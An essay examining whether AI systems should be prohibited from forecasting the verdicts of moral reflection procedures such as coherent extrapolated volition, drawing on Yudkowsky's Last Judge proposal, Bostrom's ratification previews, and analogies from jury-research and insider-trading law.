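# Prohibiting AI systems from forecasting the results of moral reflection procedures

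## Moral reflection procedures and forecasts of their verdicts

A moral reflection procedure is a specified way of getting from the values people hold now to the values they would hold after more knowledge, thought or discussion. Its final conclusion is called the verdict. Several writers on advanced AI have suggested that humanity should use such a procedure for its largest decisions, such as what goals to give a machine far more capable than any person. The people or groups who first pick the procedure are called the choosers. Choosers with opposed values may still agree on a procedure, partly because none of them knows whom its verdict will favour. An AI system that could predict the verdict would remove that ignorance, and one conceivable response is to prohibit the prediction.

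### Why leave a moral question to a procedure

The usual argument begins with the mistakes of earlier generations. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of careful planning before humanity spreads through space, points out that settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, those who left sixty years ago would have taken segregation, and those leaving today might take factory farming. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference entry, says that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligent machine, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Anyone who suspects that the present generation is making similar mistakes has a reason to write down a way of correcting today's values rather than treat them as final.

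In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) complained that none of the designers who offered a short list of moral principles for an AI to follow had stopped to ask "what if I got the Four Great Moral Principles wrong?"

In a reply to *For A Deep Reflection*, a reader fairly objects that a long chain of reasoning that nobody checks against experience may end further from the truth than it began, because each step can go wrong. The essay answers doubts of this kind by arguing that anyone who expects more reflection to make decisions worse should probably want people to reflect less than they do now. This argument overlooks the possibility that reflection helps up to a point and does harm beyond it. Still, the objection applies mainly to procedures that consist only of thinking, and a procedure can also include trying things out.

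### Three candidates

The most developed candidate is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the subject of Yudkowsky's paper. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition". CEV extends the idea to all of humanity and to much larger gaps than one missing fact. An AI would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of preferences count along with the number of people who hold them, so a weak, confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. Where the wishes do not converge, the AI should hold back. In Arbital's illustration, it keeps a runaway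 machine from killing everyone but leaves people to choose their own pizza toppings. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point, since extrapolated humanity might decide first of all to replace it.

In the long reflection, actual people do the thinking. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in his book *The Precipice* that humanity, once safe from extinction and comparable disasters, should take its time to work out which future it wants. One early statement of the idea, collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, ties it to a particular irreversible choice, whether to try to spread to the stars. The philosopher William MacAskill promoted the idea alongside Ord but has since widened it. In *Viatopia* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, the long reflection is one possible form of a more general aim: a society that is on course for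 a very good future but does not yet know what that future looks like. The reflection also need not be long. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, once AI systems can do most intellectual work, a few years might achieve more than humans could in a thousand.

The third candidate, a deliberating assembly helped by AI, has no standard design. It might consist of several hundred delegates, elected or drawn by lot, who debate a question over months while AI systems check their facts and lay out the arguments. Forethought lists, among the marks of a well-placed society, collective deliberation structured so that better arguments win out over time. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on moral reasoning for people who doubt that there are objective moral truths, describes a version for one person. It imagines someone in a comfortable house with a superintelligent adviser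 who can answer philosophical questions and set up simulated experiences. The essay also warns that such an adviser may not be able to stay fully neutral, because its wording and its choice of what to mention will shape what the person concludes. AI systems advising an assembly would face the same difficulty.

### Whether different procedures end in the same place

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole* divides a moral reflection procedure into an environment, meaning the options a person has while reflecting, and a strategy, meaning how the person uses them. Small changes to either might change the result. For example, the order in which people encounter ideas can matter. One person may come to moral philosophy through the work of Peter Singer and later meet a quite different set of ideas, while another meets them in the reverse order. If people grow more attached to their principles each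 time their beliefs settle into a stable arrangement, these two may still disagree after hearing exactly the same arguments, because each was already attached to the earlier ideas when the later ones came up. This is called path dependence. The essay concludes, quoting the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that a person's reflected values are not simply waiting to be discovered, and that at some point the person has to make choices that the procedure cannot settle.

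Reflection is even more likely to lead to different verdicts when several people begin from different starting points. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. On this view, people agree morally today partly because they have done so little reflection. The essay adds that even two people who arrived at classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise happiness, would need to agree on what happiness is and which kinds of brain or computer produce most of it. Someone must also decide how much weight the procedure gives to intuitions against simple principles, and how far people are willing to move from their starting values.

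The walking analogy is limited because it assumes that the steps are at least partly random, which is the point in dispute. If good arguments pull everyone the same way, people who start out in different directions will end up agreeing. Forethought grants that much moral disagreement may come from factual or logical errors that AI could clear up, and that people are more likely to reach the same beliefs if there are objective moral facts. It still doesn't expect wide agreement, because people might not want to act on such facts even if they found them. Yudkowsky left the matter open in 2004, saying that different reasonable definitions of CEV might lead to different stable end points or to essentially the same one. Nobody has run any of these procedures at scale, so the evidence on both sides consists of argument.

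Procedures can also differ in whose values they take as input. Arbital's entry counts every living person equally. A comment beneath it lists alternatives, such as weighting people by their present influence, including everyone who has ever lived, and including those who would have existed in future generations. None of these is obviously the natural choice, so the people choosing a procedure may have much to disagree about if they can foresee what each option would lead to.

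### What a forecast is

A forecast, as the word is used here, is a set of probabilities over the verdicts that a procedure might reach, made before the choosers have committed themselves to it. Take a question on which moral theories come apart sharply. Totalism measures a population by its total welfare, and so may favour creating enormous numbers of barely happy minds. Critical-level views count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold, and may regard the same outcome as a disaster. A forecast for one version of the long reflection might give 60 percent to a totalist verdict, 25 percent to a critical-level verdict and 15 percent to no settled verdict at all. (The numbers are invented.)

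Some notation shows when such a forecast would matter. Let *P(v | R)* be the probability that procedure *R* ends in verdict *v*, and let *u(v)* be how good a particular chooser thinks that verdict would be. The chooser's expected value for the procedure is then

*EV(R) = Σ P(v | R) · u(v)*,

with the sum taken over all possible verdicts. If every procedure were certain to converge on a single verdict *v\**, this would equal *u(v\*)* for every *R*. The forecast would give nobody a reason to prefer one procedure to another, however much some of them disliked *v\**. It could still give them a reason to refuse all the procedures. The quarrel over which procedure to use needs divergence: *P(v | R)* has to differ from one *R* to the next, and the choosers have to rank the verdicts differently.

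Even a perfect forecaster may be able to give only probabilities. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are themselves unpredictable, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. A path-dependent procedure has this kind of spread, so no amount of computing would reduce its forecast to a single answer.

People already make rough forecasts of their own moral reflection. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole* notes that people who would guard their existing convictions during reflection can partly predict where it would lead, while more open-minded people can predict much less. AI could change the scale and precision of these forecasts. Forethought expects that machine thinking will take so few resources that each person can run billions of personal reflection processes, each simulating millions of years of thought from different starting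 points. Counting how those runs ended would produce a forecast. If seven in ten reached a totalist verdict, the estimated probability of that verdict would be about 70 percent, provided that the simulations were faithful.

Forecasting a procedure's verdict is different from running the procedure. The difference is clear for the long reflection, because a computer's estimate of what generations of debate would conclude is not the debate. The difference is small for CEV, which is itself a prediction of what people would want under conditions that never occur. The same computation could be either a forecast or the procedure itself, depending on whether the choosers have already bound themselves to the result.

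Judging whether a procedure is fair is different from forecasting its verdict. People can examine who takes part, how much each voice counts and whether anyone can cheat without knowing what the actual participants would conclude. For example, a 2023 note in Arbital's entry credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one proposed bargaining rule, under which each party would have a random chance of becoming dictator if talks failed. Suppose that 1 percent of people wanted to ruin everyone else's future, and that ruin is a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. The others would then concede almost anything to avoid a 1 percent chance of such a dictator. This criticism depends on what the rule would do with a hypothetical population and includes no estimate about the real one. If a prohibition on forecasts also covered such criticism, the people choosing a procedure would be unable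 to spot a dangerous one.

### The problem and the proposed ban

People can agree on a method even when they disagree widely about the answer. An Arbital entry gives the example of two scientists, one of whom puts the mass of the electron at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other at a millionth of that. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and neither would accept a figure halfway between. They might still agree to give the AI sound rules for weighing evidence and let it work out the answer. According to the entry, this is easier if the AI has not yet produced an answer or does not tell them what it is. The analogy is imperfect. The electron's mass is a matter of fact, and a scientist who gets it wrong can come to see the error, but a person whose values are rejected by a reflection procedure may not come to see those values as mistaken.

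A ban would address the risk that forecasts lead people to fight when they could otherwise have agreed on a procedure, even though their values haven't changed. While nobody knows the verdict, everyone choosing a procedure can regard it as a fair way to find out what they would all want on reflection, and nobody can easily show the others that a rival procedure would suit them better. Yudkowsky wrote of cautious AI projects with different values that "as long as we didn't know, we could agree not to care" whether they had anything to fight over. Once there is a credible forecast, people can see which procedure is likely to favour their own side. Those who expect to lose have a reason to withdraw, or to demand different rules about who counts and the order in which people hear the arguments, and those who expect to win have a reason to resist.

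Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) supports this reasoning. It argues that some bargains are possible only while the parties do not know how things will turn out, just as nobody can insure a house against lightning after lightning has struck it. In one example, Adam agrees to pay Annie if extensive AI reflection concludes that there are objective moral facts, and Annie agrees to pay Adam if it concludes the opposite. They have to make the deal before the conclusion is known. The support is indirect, because Adam and Annie are betting on a verdict while the choosers are picking a way to reach one. In both cases there is a risk that Forethought identifies, which is that people who bind themselves early do so when they understand least and may come to think that they reasoned badly.

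A ban would forbid AI systems from forecasting the verdicts of reflection procedures until the choosers had committed themselves. A milder rule might restrict only who hears a forecast or what they do with it. No such rule appears to exist in law or in any AI company's policy, and no one seems to have published a full proposal for one. Parts of the idea appear in Yudkowsky's remark about not knowing, Arbital's aside about an AI that does not reveal its answer, and Forethought's case for early bargains. None of these sources calls for a prohibition, but Yudkowsky's paper comes closest because it also considers whether anyone should look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acts on it.

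## Yudkowsky's 2004 arguments about looking at the outcome

Yudkowsky wanted the people who build a CEV not to know what humanity's extrapolated wishes would turn out to be, because knowing might tempt them to interfere. But he also thought it reckless to start such a powerful machine without checking what it would do. He wrote that the problem deserved its own essay, which he might not have time to write.

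### Nothing to fight over

One of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV was to give people alive today no motive to fight over the AI's starting design. In his example, anyone may advise the programmers, but they delete the adviser's name from the advice before reading it. A man named Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world, then has nothing useful to ask for, and nobody else would want the programmers to listen to him. With their names removed, people can only recommend general policies, and Yudkowsky thought cautious people with very different values might recommend much the same one.

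Yudkowsky deliberately uses a hard test case that people sometimes asked him about, an AI written by al-Qaeda programmers. He imagines programmers who keep all of al-Qaeda's moral views but are also competent, and afraid that some mistake of their own will ruin the future of Islam. To guard against errors they cannot see, they ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence, and resolve to follow it themselves. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be pointless, since he would never do it. Yudkowsky thinks they would instead tell him to distrust his present self, to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also ask him to extrapolate far enough to reach the point where, they believe, everyone sees the truth of Islam.

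So the imagined terrorists accept CEV because they expect to win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) made the same point more openly in *Superintelligence*, his book on the risks of advanced AI. A member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association might both reject a compromise under which girls went to school only up to ninth grade. Yet both could endorse CEV, because each is convinced that better-informed people would agree with them. Suppose each thinks they have an 80 percent chance of being vindicated. They cannot both be right, so their true chances cannot add up to more than 100 percent. At least one of them is therefore overconfident, and any forecast they both believed would disappoint at least one of them.

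Yudkowsky's remark about cautious projects that agree not to care whether they have anything to fight over describes a different basis for peace, because the people in those projects know that they are ignorant of the outcome. The Taliban member and the Humanist each think they already know the verdict, and a forecast could take away the belief that made one of them cooperate.

Yudkowsky was willing to protect such beliefs. He preferred that the al-Qaeda programmers go on picturing Islam triumphant and leave the machine alone. If somebody did have to check the outcome, he would advise the programmers to set up a lot of safeguards: "I don't want them to discover that we'll ...". Protecting these beliefs is harder to defend than shared ignorance, because it relies on one party being mistaken, and Yudkowsky suspects that they are. His partial defence is that he says he follows whatever advice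 he would give the terrorists, which would seem to rule out checking that humanity ends up agreeing with him.

Not knowing the outcome also makes it harder to cheat over details. The result of a CEV might depend on the random number that starts the program, and Yudkowsky joked that with the right number a reader could end up ruling Australia. Since nobody knows which number that is, he saw little point in fighting over it, and proposed rolling thirteen dice and auctioning them on eBay afterwards. If someone could forecast the result for each number, people would have a reason to rig the roll. Yudkowsky also hoped that the extrapolation would take his own choices into account, but in a way he didn't understand well enough to manipulate.

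Groups would still have some motives for conflict even if nobody could forecast the outcome. Bostrom points out that a selfish group might try to exclude others from the population whose wishes the AI extrapolates, so that each remaining person gets a larger share. Groups might also fight because they doubt that a rival's AI will work as its builders claim. He adds that some religious believers put faith above reason, and might not regard CEV as the best guide even if they expected its reasoning to be flawless.

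### A fee for speculation

Yudkowsky also tried early on to restrain human forecasting. As an experiment, he announced that anyone who wanted to argue on SL4, a futurist mailing list, about what CEV would output or what kind of world it would create had to donate to the Singularity Institute, which published his paper. A donation of $10 covered 48 hours of argument, $50 covered a month, $200 covered a year, and $1,000 covered the whole period until the singularity. Past donations counted. Technical discussion and pointing out problems remained free, but he promised to charge anyone who tried to pass off speculation as a problem. It is unclear whether anyone paid.

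Yudkowsky charged the fee because he thought speculation wasted time, and he said nothing there about it provoking conflict. In his view, people enjoyed arguing about whether extrapolated humanity would favour Democrats or Republicans, while someone was likely to build a badly designed AI that killed everyone. But the fee had a problem that any restriction on forecasts would share, because speculation about the output can also point to a possible flaw in the design. For example, Yudkowsky's own paper considers whether 80 percent of humanity might turn out to be selfish and vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He would have had to decide whether raising that possibility counted as speculation before charging for it.

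Yudkowsky also thought that a running CEV should not argue with people or even show them its internal reasoning, because he guessed that doing so would hurt them. He wanted people to invent their own philosophies. If they fell into the habit of asking their extrapolated volition for answers, the AI would be extrapolating people whose only way of settling a moral question was to ask the AI, and it would have no independent moral reasoning to extrapolate from. A long reflection could fail in a similar way if the participants had read a credible forecast of its conclusion and saw no reason to go on thinking.

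The restraints in Yudkowsky's paper limit what people may see of the AI's predictions and how often they may act on what they have seen. He did not propose a general ban on forecasting by AI, and CEV could not operate under a ban that covered it, because CEV is itself a prediction. Bostrom notes that the AI would have to begin with rough estimates of people's extrapolated wishes and act on them while improving them. For example, it should avoid running simulations full of suffering if it estimates that extrapolated humanity would condemn them. Yudkowsky did not discuss how to stop a rival project from making its own forecast.

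### The case for looking

A CEV might work exactly as designed and still harm people because its programmers had misjudged what the design would do. Yudkowsky's general safety rule was to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". For a CEV, this means the programmers should not set the AI irrevocably in motion until they have verified that it is much better than they are at checking whether such a machine behaves sensibly. He warned that individually trustworthy parts may not be trustworthy when combined. He expected a finished theory of safe AI to settle whether a person also had to look at the final outcome.

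Arbital later illustrated the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. In one version, they look at the outcome before running it, find no glorious deaths in battle, and are horrified. In the other, they refuse on principle to look, so they miss a fault in their design, and the machine turns their world into paperclips.

Yudkowsky takes the first danger seriously and asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad to see slavery gone, but he thinks most would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and perhaps wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Other viewers would have objected that federal law forced a view about black people on every state. He considers it guaranteed that something in a good future will horrify people today, as the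 twentieth century would have horrified people in the eighteenth.

If Yudkowsky is right, horror is at most weak evidence that an extrapolation has gone wrong. The example works because most readers approve of what changed between 1800 and 2000, so they can see that the viewers would have been mistaken. But a terrible future would also have horrified those viewers, and they could not have told the two futures apart by their horror alone.

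Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge as a way to look at the outcome without handing control to the programmers. They would choose a tolerant, broad-minded person to examine the outcome and report only 1 or 0, so that everyone else could learn whether to go ahead without learning which side the outcome favoured. Arbital adds that the rest could be kept secret by putting the judge, a volunteer, in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. It also warns that the simulated future might contain material capable of manipulating whoever examines it.

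The judge's task could be very hard. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, future humanity decides to let infants follow their own wishes, and six-month-olds do not wish to become ordinary human beings. The judge would see weeping parents, read sophisticated moral arguments for the policy, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky did not expect this outcome, but he admitted that he would get at least one of ten such questions wrong.

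### Three tries

Yudkowsky argues that programmers have no right to steer a running CEV, since that would amount to taking over the world. They do have the right to switch it off, or to let a Last Judge do so, because a refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before. But repeated refusals can become a way of steering. After rejecting one design, the programmers might extrapolate from an idealised generic human instead of the actual population, then from a generic human with an initial push toward altruism. Yudkowsky would call it gerrymandering if they kept going until a result suited them especially well.

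He therefore allowed about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. One bit is the influence of a free choice between two possibilities. Someone who can foresee *k* outcomes and choose among them has at most log₂(*k*) bits, which is about 1.6 for three outcomes and 4 for sixteen, the number he gives as far too many. If giving up after three rejections counts as a fourth option, three tries give at most 2 bits. He thought that even one failure should make a team rethink its whole strategy before trying again.

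Bits measure how finely a person can select, and say little about how much the person gains. As an illustration, suppose that each outcome has a value between 0 and 1 by the programmer's own lights, with every value in that range equally likely and the outcomes independent of one another. The probability that all *k* outcomes fall below some value *x* is *xᵏ*, so the expected value of the best one is

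*E(best of k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)*.

The last column of the table gives the expected result for a rival whose values are exactly opposed to the programmer's, so an outcome worth *x* to the programmer is worth 1 − *x* to the rival.

| Outcomes seen | Maximum influence in bits | Expected value to the programmer | Expected value to an opposed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
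| 3 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A programmer who can look at three outcomes already gets half the improvement that selection could bring. The figures assume that the programmer can go back to an earlier outcome. If the programmer must accept or reject each outcome before seeing the next, the best strategy yields about 0.70 with three looks and 0.90 with sixteen. Real designs from a single team would probably be similar, leaving less to choose between. Even so, three tries is a considerable privilege for one side when values conflict, and it would be easier to accept if the programmers rejected only disastrous outcomes.

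Arbital gives a separate reason against many tries, which applies even to unbiased programmers. After a dozen attempts, the version that finally passes is probably the first one whose remaining flaws are hidden. Suppose that every design a team produces is disastrous and that a judge has a 10 percent chance of missing each disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one design gets through is 27 percent after three tries and 72 percent after twelve.

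Yudkowsky was more willing to let a program do some of the searching. It could vary how far it extrapolated people's wishes and try two orders of calculation, stopping at the first result in which those wishes agreed. The program would check only whether the wishes agreed, regardless of their content, so nobody could use it to favour one side. He still wanted a Last Judge to look at the answer.

### Bostrom on previews

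Bostrom discusses the same choice as "ratification", meaning human review of an AI's plans before it carries them out. He imagines developers first building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and asking it what a second AI would do if set to implement CEV. (*Superintelligence* also considers an AI that previews its own actions, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group.) The oracle could show pictures of the future, give the number of sentient beings at different times along with their average, highest and lowest well-being, and tell the life stories of a few representative individuals. Such a forecast would be far more detailed than a list of probabilities.

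The preview might expose a design error in time to scrap the design. Bostrom thinks it would be crazy to run the code if even a superintelligence could predict nothing about what it would do. But he also sees that opposing factions might stop supporting CEV once they "could see in advance what the verdict would be". Sponsors of an AI built to do what is morally right might lose their nerve on learning what sacrifices morality required. And people who could reject every outcome they disliked might end up with a future fitted too closely to their present tastes, with no room for surprise or unplanned growth.

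On balance, Yudkowsky thought it prudent to look at the outcome. Citing the Last Judge, he suggested giving the reviewer a simple veto that could be used only a few times before the developers abandoned the whole project. This limits how far the reviewer can steer the result, but not what the reviewer learns. If the reviewer let slip which religion had died out, the factions could start fighting even if no one had used a veto.

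*Superintelligence 25*, a later post for the same reading group, objects that these benefits far outweigh the drawbacks. A team that sees a substantial chance of its AI destroying the world would not give up an effective check merely because sponsors might discover that they wanted a larger share. This argument is persuasive for a single team whose sponsors have no other way to get what they want. It is less persuasive when disappointed sponsors can leave and rush to build a rival AI, because the quarrel could then cause the kind of catastrophe the check was meant to prevent. Bostrom values peace partly because conflict hinders cooperation on safety.

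The post also proposes that if a preview shows people which side a plan favours, they could replace some of the lost uncertainty with deliberate randomness, for example by drawing lots between several acceptable designs. But they would have to agree to the lottery, and anyone who expected to get their way without it would have little reason to agree.

### Whether a judge would catch the error

A preview helps only if reviewers can recognise what is wrong with the outcome. *Superintelligence 25* doubts that they often will. If human values are so subtle that the developers have failed to convey them to an AI, the AI probably won't know which parts of the future its reviewers would object to, and so probably won't point them out. Reviewers would notice a crude disaster, such as a lifeless planet, without the AI's help, so this doubt applies mainly to using previews to catch subtle mistakes.

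*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is still urgent to work out what goal an AI should have, even with a judge who has an off switch. The switch may fail, and if the developers launched only because they trusted it, it will have helped cause the disaster. Reckless developers may remove it because they are sure their chosen goal is correct. More careful developers may disable it after it stops several launches, if they believe it is faulty and fear that a rival is about to launch something worse. The post compares the judge to a seatbelt, which is useful to a sensible driver but becomes dangerous if the driver thinks it makes crashes harmless.

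Its longest argument concerns a different kind of judge from Yudkowsky's. The post assumes that the switch belongs to an extrapolated version of a person, here called Steve. If the designers have misunderstood what a human mind is, the extrapolation may produce something that is not really Steve. It might understand that the AI's goal is terrible and still allow the launch, because it knows that it is not human and feels uneasy about vetoing a human decision. The AI would not object, since a mistaken goal is still its goal. The real Steve would not object either, since he joined the project because he saw nothing wrong with the goal. Yudkowsky's 2004 judge was an ordinary living person, so this argument does not apply there, but the simpler ones about switches that fail or that somebody disables still do.

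Arbital's later proposal would have the extrapolated selves of the project's contributors vote yes or no on the result for all humanity. If they voted no, the AI would try again without those parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. A second no would end the attempt. No living person would see the future, which removes the temptation to meddle. But this check is more vulnerable because the checkers come out of the same kind of process as the result they are checking, and a false assumption about human minds could corrupt both in the same way.

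The LessWrong post accepts that a judge may be worth having, and asks people to examine the goal itself before relying on one. Part of that examination needs no forecast. For instance, the post asks whether a person with no special connection to the project would have any real influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts, and someone could answer this by reading the design.

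## What exactly a ban would forbid

Many activities fall between judging a procedure's fairness and forecasting its verdict, so a ban would need careful definitions. Legislators have long written rules that keep jurors away from outside information and stop stock traders from trading on confidential information, and a ban could reuse much of their wording.

### Making, telling and acting

A production ban forbids making a forecast at all. England and Wales have a rule of this kind for jurors. Under the *Juries Act 1974*, a juror who researches the case during the trial can go to prison for up to two years. Research means intentionally seeking information that the juror knows, or ought to know, may be relevant, and it includes visiting a place, conducting an experiment or asking somebody else to look. Breaches are hard to detect. A juror can search the web at home in a minute, and the Crown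 Prosecution Service's *Juror Misconduct Offences* (2022) notes that although judges can order jurors to hand over their phones, this power does not let anyone read the data on them. An AI forecast would also be a private computation that might leave no trace visible to outsiders. But a production ban that worked would protect the choosers better than any other rule, because there would be no forecast to leak or exploit.

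A disclosure ban lets people make a forecast but forbids them to share it. Jurors are also subject to a ban of this kind, since sharing forbidden research with another juror is a separate offence from doing it. Such a ban would suit a safety team that had good reasons to make the forecast. It fails as soon as one member reveals the forecast, and punishing that person would not make the choosers forget it.

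A use ban would let people know the forecast but forbid them to act on it, so someone would have to judge their motives. Suppose delegates from a religious bloc learn that an assembly drawn by lot would probably reach a secular verdict, and then object that drawing lots is unfair to small countries. They may sincerely believe this, and some may have said so before the forecast came out. To enforce the ban, a court would have to decide whether they would have objected without the forecast.

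Jury law tries to avoid this problem by looking at conduct. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, jurors commit an offence if someone could reasonably conclude from their behaviour that they intend to decide on something other than the evidence. In 2013, before that offence existed, a court held a juror in contempt for a Facebook post that showed strong prejudice against the defendant because of the charge, but few delegates would reveal a bias so openly.

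American securities law is blunter. Under the US stock-market regulator's rule *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading*, traders can be liable for knowing secret information when they trade, whether or not they are shown to have used it. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that awareness is enough, apart from some listed defences, because the regulator thinks that a trader who knows a secret "inevitably makes use of that information". This is tolerable for traders, who can stay out of the market for a while. But if people choosing a reflection procedure had to stand aside once they knew the forecast, they would lose any say over the procedure, and anyone could disqualify an opponent by emailing them the forecast.

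A ban copied from market rules would also not stop choosers from declining to sign, which is how they would mostly act on a forecast they disliked. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (2024) forbids people with inside information to buy, to sell, or to cancel or change an existing order, but it does not list deciding against a purchase. A rule that made choosers sign anyway would replace agreement with compulsion.

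Keeping the people who know a forecast away from the people who decide may be easier than requiring anyone to ignore what they know. *AIMED* (Rivelli, 2025), a proposed method for ethical deliberation with AI help, allows an AI to suggest options but gives its output no weight as a reason for choosing one. A committee of different people then decides without the AI. The European regulation similarly lets a company trade while some of its staff hold inside information, as long as they don't influence whoever makes the decision. But Rivelli's committee still picks from a list that an AI helped to write, and a forecast could have shaped that list.

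### Scope, precision and duration

The juror rule binds only the people sworn to try the case, so a journalist may still research it. Governments with thousands of advisers might choose the procedure for humanity, so a ban that covered only their delegates would achieve little. The market regulation covers anyone who has inside information and knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information. A ban on AI forecasts would probably have to be as broad, covering both the company that runs a model and the customer who asks it for a forecast.

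The ban would also have to specify which verdicts it covers. People often predict their own changes of mind, so a sensible ban would cover only procedures that the choosers are considering for a binding collective decision. It would have to include near copies of those procedures, or a laboratory could forecast the verdict of an assembly with 499 delegates while the choosers debated one with 500. It would also have to include partial results, as the market regulation does when it treats a step in a long process as inside information if the step would qualify on its own. A ban on forecasting CEV would need a clause like this because CEV might first produce a better procedure to replace itself, and anyone who foresaw the replacement could foresee much of what came after. The Juries Act exempts people who need information for a reason unconnected with the case, and a similar exemption could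 protect a psychologist who studies how people change their minds.

A ban would have to set a low threshold for how precise a prediction must be before it counts. Someone choosing between procedures *R* and *S* cares about the gap in expected value, *EV(R) − EV(S)*, and a forecast matters if it makes that gap large enough to justify a dispute. Take someone who values a totalist verdict at 1 and any other at 0, and who expects a totalist verdict with 50 percent probability under either procedure. The gap is zero. If a forecast then gives 55 percent under *R* and 45 percent under *S*, the gap becomes 0.10. This person will let the matter drop if the burden of insisting on *R* is 0.15 on the same scale, but will insist if the burden is only 0.05 and success is certain. People who think that the whole future depends on the verdict may find even a small shift worth disputing.

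European judges set a low threshold for precision in insider-dealing cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *In order to prevent insider dealing, information must be made public* (2015) reports a ruling that information can be precise even if nobody can tell from it whether a price will rise or fall. Otherwise, people could profit from inside information and claim that they were uncertain about its effect. The equivalent here would be a forecast that one of two blocs will lose almost everything, with no indication of which. A cautious bloc may still want to leave.

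A threshold of this kind can apply to bans on disclosing or using a forecast, but not to a ban on producing one, because nobody knows how precise an answer will be until they have computed it. A production ban has to be based on the question instead, like the Juries Act's ban on jurors seeking information that "may be relevant".

Just as the ban on juror research ends when the judge discharges the jury, a ban on forecasts would end when the choosers commit themselves. Commitment should mean that they can no longer easily withdraw, because if they could revoke a signature, they could still act on a forecast published the next day. The market regulation similarly allows people to trade if they do so only to meet an obligation they took on in good faith before they learned the secret.

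The rule must also cover forecasts that get out early. In 2018 a Swedish bus company called Hybricon lost a public contract, and the buyer emailed the news to five companies and 22 other people. Under Swedish law, anyone could have asked to see the decision. The European court still held that the news was inside information until Hybricon published it in the prescribed way, 48 minutes after the email. Mathijs Giltjes and Arnoud Pijls, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When Is Information Public Under the European Market Abuse Regulation?* (2026), argue that the court cannot have meant this as a general rule, because investors who watched a factory burn down, or read about it on social media, would then have to wait for the company to announce the fire before they could trade. A strict ban on forecasts would be absurd in the same way, since the choosers would have to act as though they did not know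 what everyone knew. But if the ban lapsed once a forecast was common knowledge, anyone could end it by leaking one widely enough.

### Content and process

A ban could cover forecasts of content, such as "the procedure will favour bloc A", but allow forecasts of process, such as "a faction will capture the procedure". Reviewers could then still warn people about procedures that are easy to rig. Whether this compromise works depends on what people can infer from the warning.

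Suppose there are two blocs, and that a procedure nobody captures is equally likely to favour either. Let *c* be the probability that a faction captures it, and *q* the probability that the faction, if there is one, belongs to bloc A. Assume that a captured procedure always favours the bloc that captured it. Then

*P(A is favoured) = (1 − c)/2 + cq*.

If *q* is 0.5, the answer is 0.5 whatever the value of *c*, so the warning doesn't reveal which bloc is more likely to be favoured. But if bloc A supplies most of the procedure's staff, so that *q* is 0.9, a forecast that raises the probability of capture from 10 to 80 percent also raises A's chance of being favoured from 54 to 82 percent. Anyone who knows who employs the staff can calculate this, even though the forecast never mentions bloc A.

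The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar inference in *Finansinspektionen v Carnegie Investment Bank AB* (2026). Carnegie, a Swedish bank, had received an email saying that the chief executive of the video game company Starbreeze was on its list of insiders and could not sell his shares. The email gave no reason. The court considered being on the list neutral in itself, but held that the ban on selling necessarily implied that he knew of something bad for the company. It left the Swedish courts to decide whether this particular email counted as inside information. Carnegie also argued that the email was wrong, because Starbreeze had not yet put him on the list when the email was sent. The court replied that credible information can be inside information even if it turns out to be incorrect. A ban on forecasts should likewise cover credible predictions that turn out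 to be false, since they can break up an agreement if people believe them.

People may also disagree about what counts as capture. If a gifted preacher wins over most of an assembly, her followers and opponents will argue over whether it was persuasion or capture. An AI's prediction of capture depends on a judgment about which changes of mind are legitimate, and the blocs may be quarrelling about that judgment.

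Reviewers could avoid much of this by reporting weaknesses in the design without probabilities. "The staff can change the agenda without anyone's consent" is true whichever bloc supplies the staff, and it describes a flaw the choosers can fix. Reviewers can separate content from process fairly well when they report defects found by reading the rules, but mostly cannot when they predict what particular people will do.

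### Five cases

A workable ban would let a user ask a chatbot what they would think about eating meat after a year of study, but would forbid deliberately combining many such answers into a collective forecast. The single question should be allowed because nobody is proposing to settle a collective question by that user's year of study. However, CEV is built from questions like this about every living person, and a company that put the question to models of a million representative customers could combine the answers into a rough forecast for everyone. The forecast would miss how people change one another's minds, though Yudkowsky thought that even very crude models of individuals might correctly predict some aspects of the outcome.

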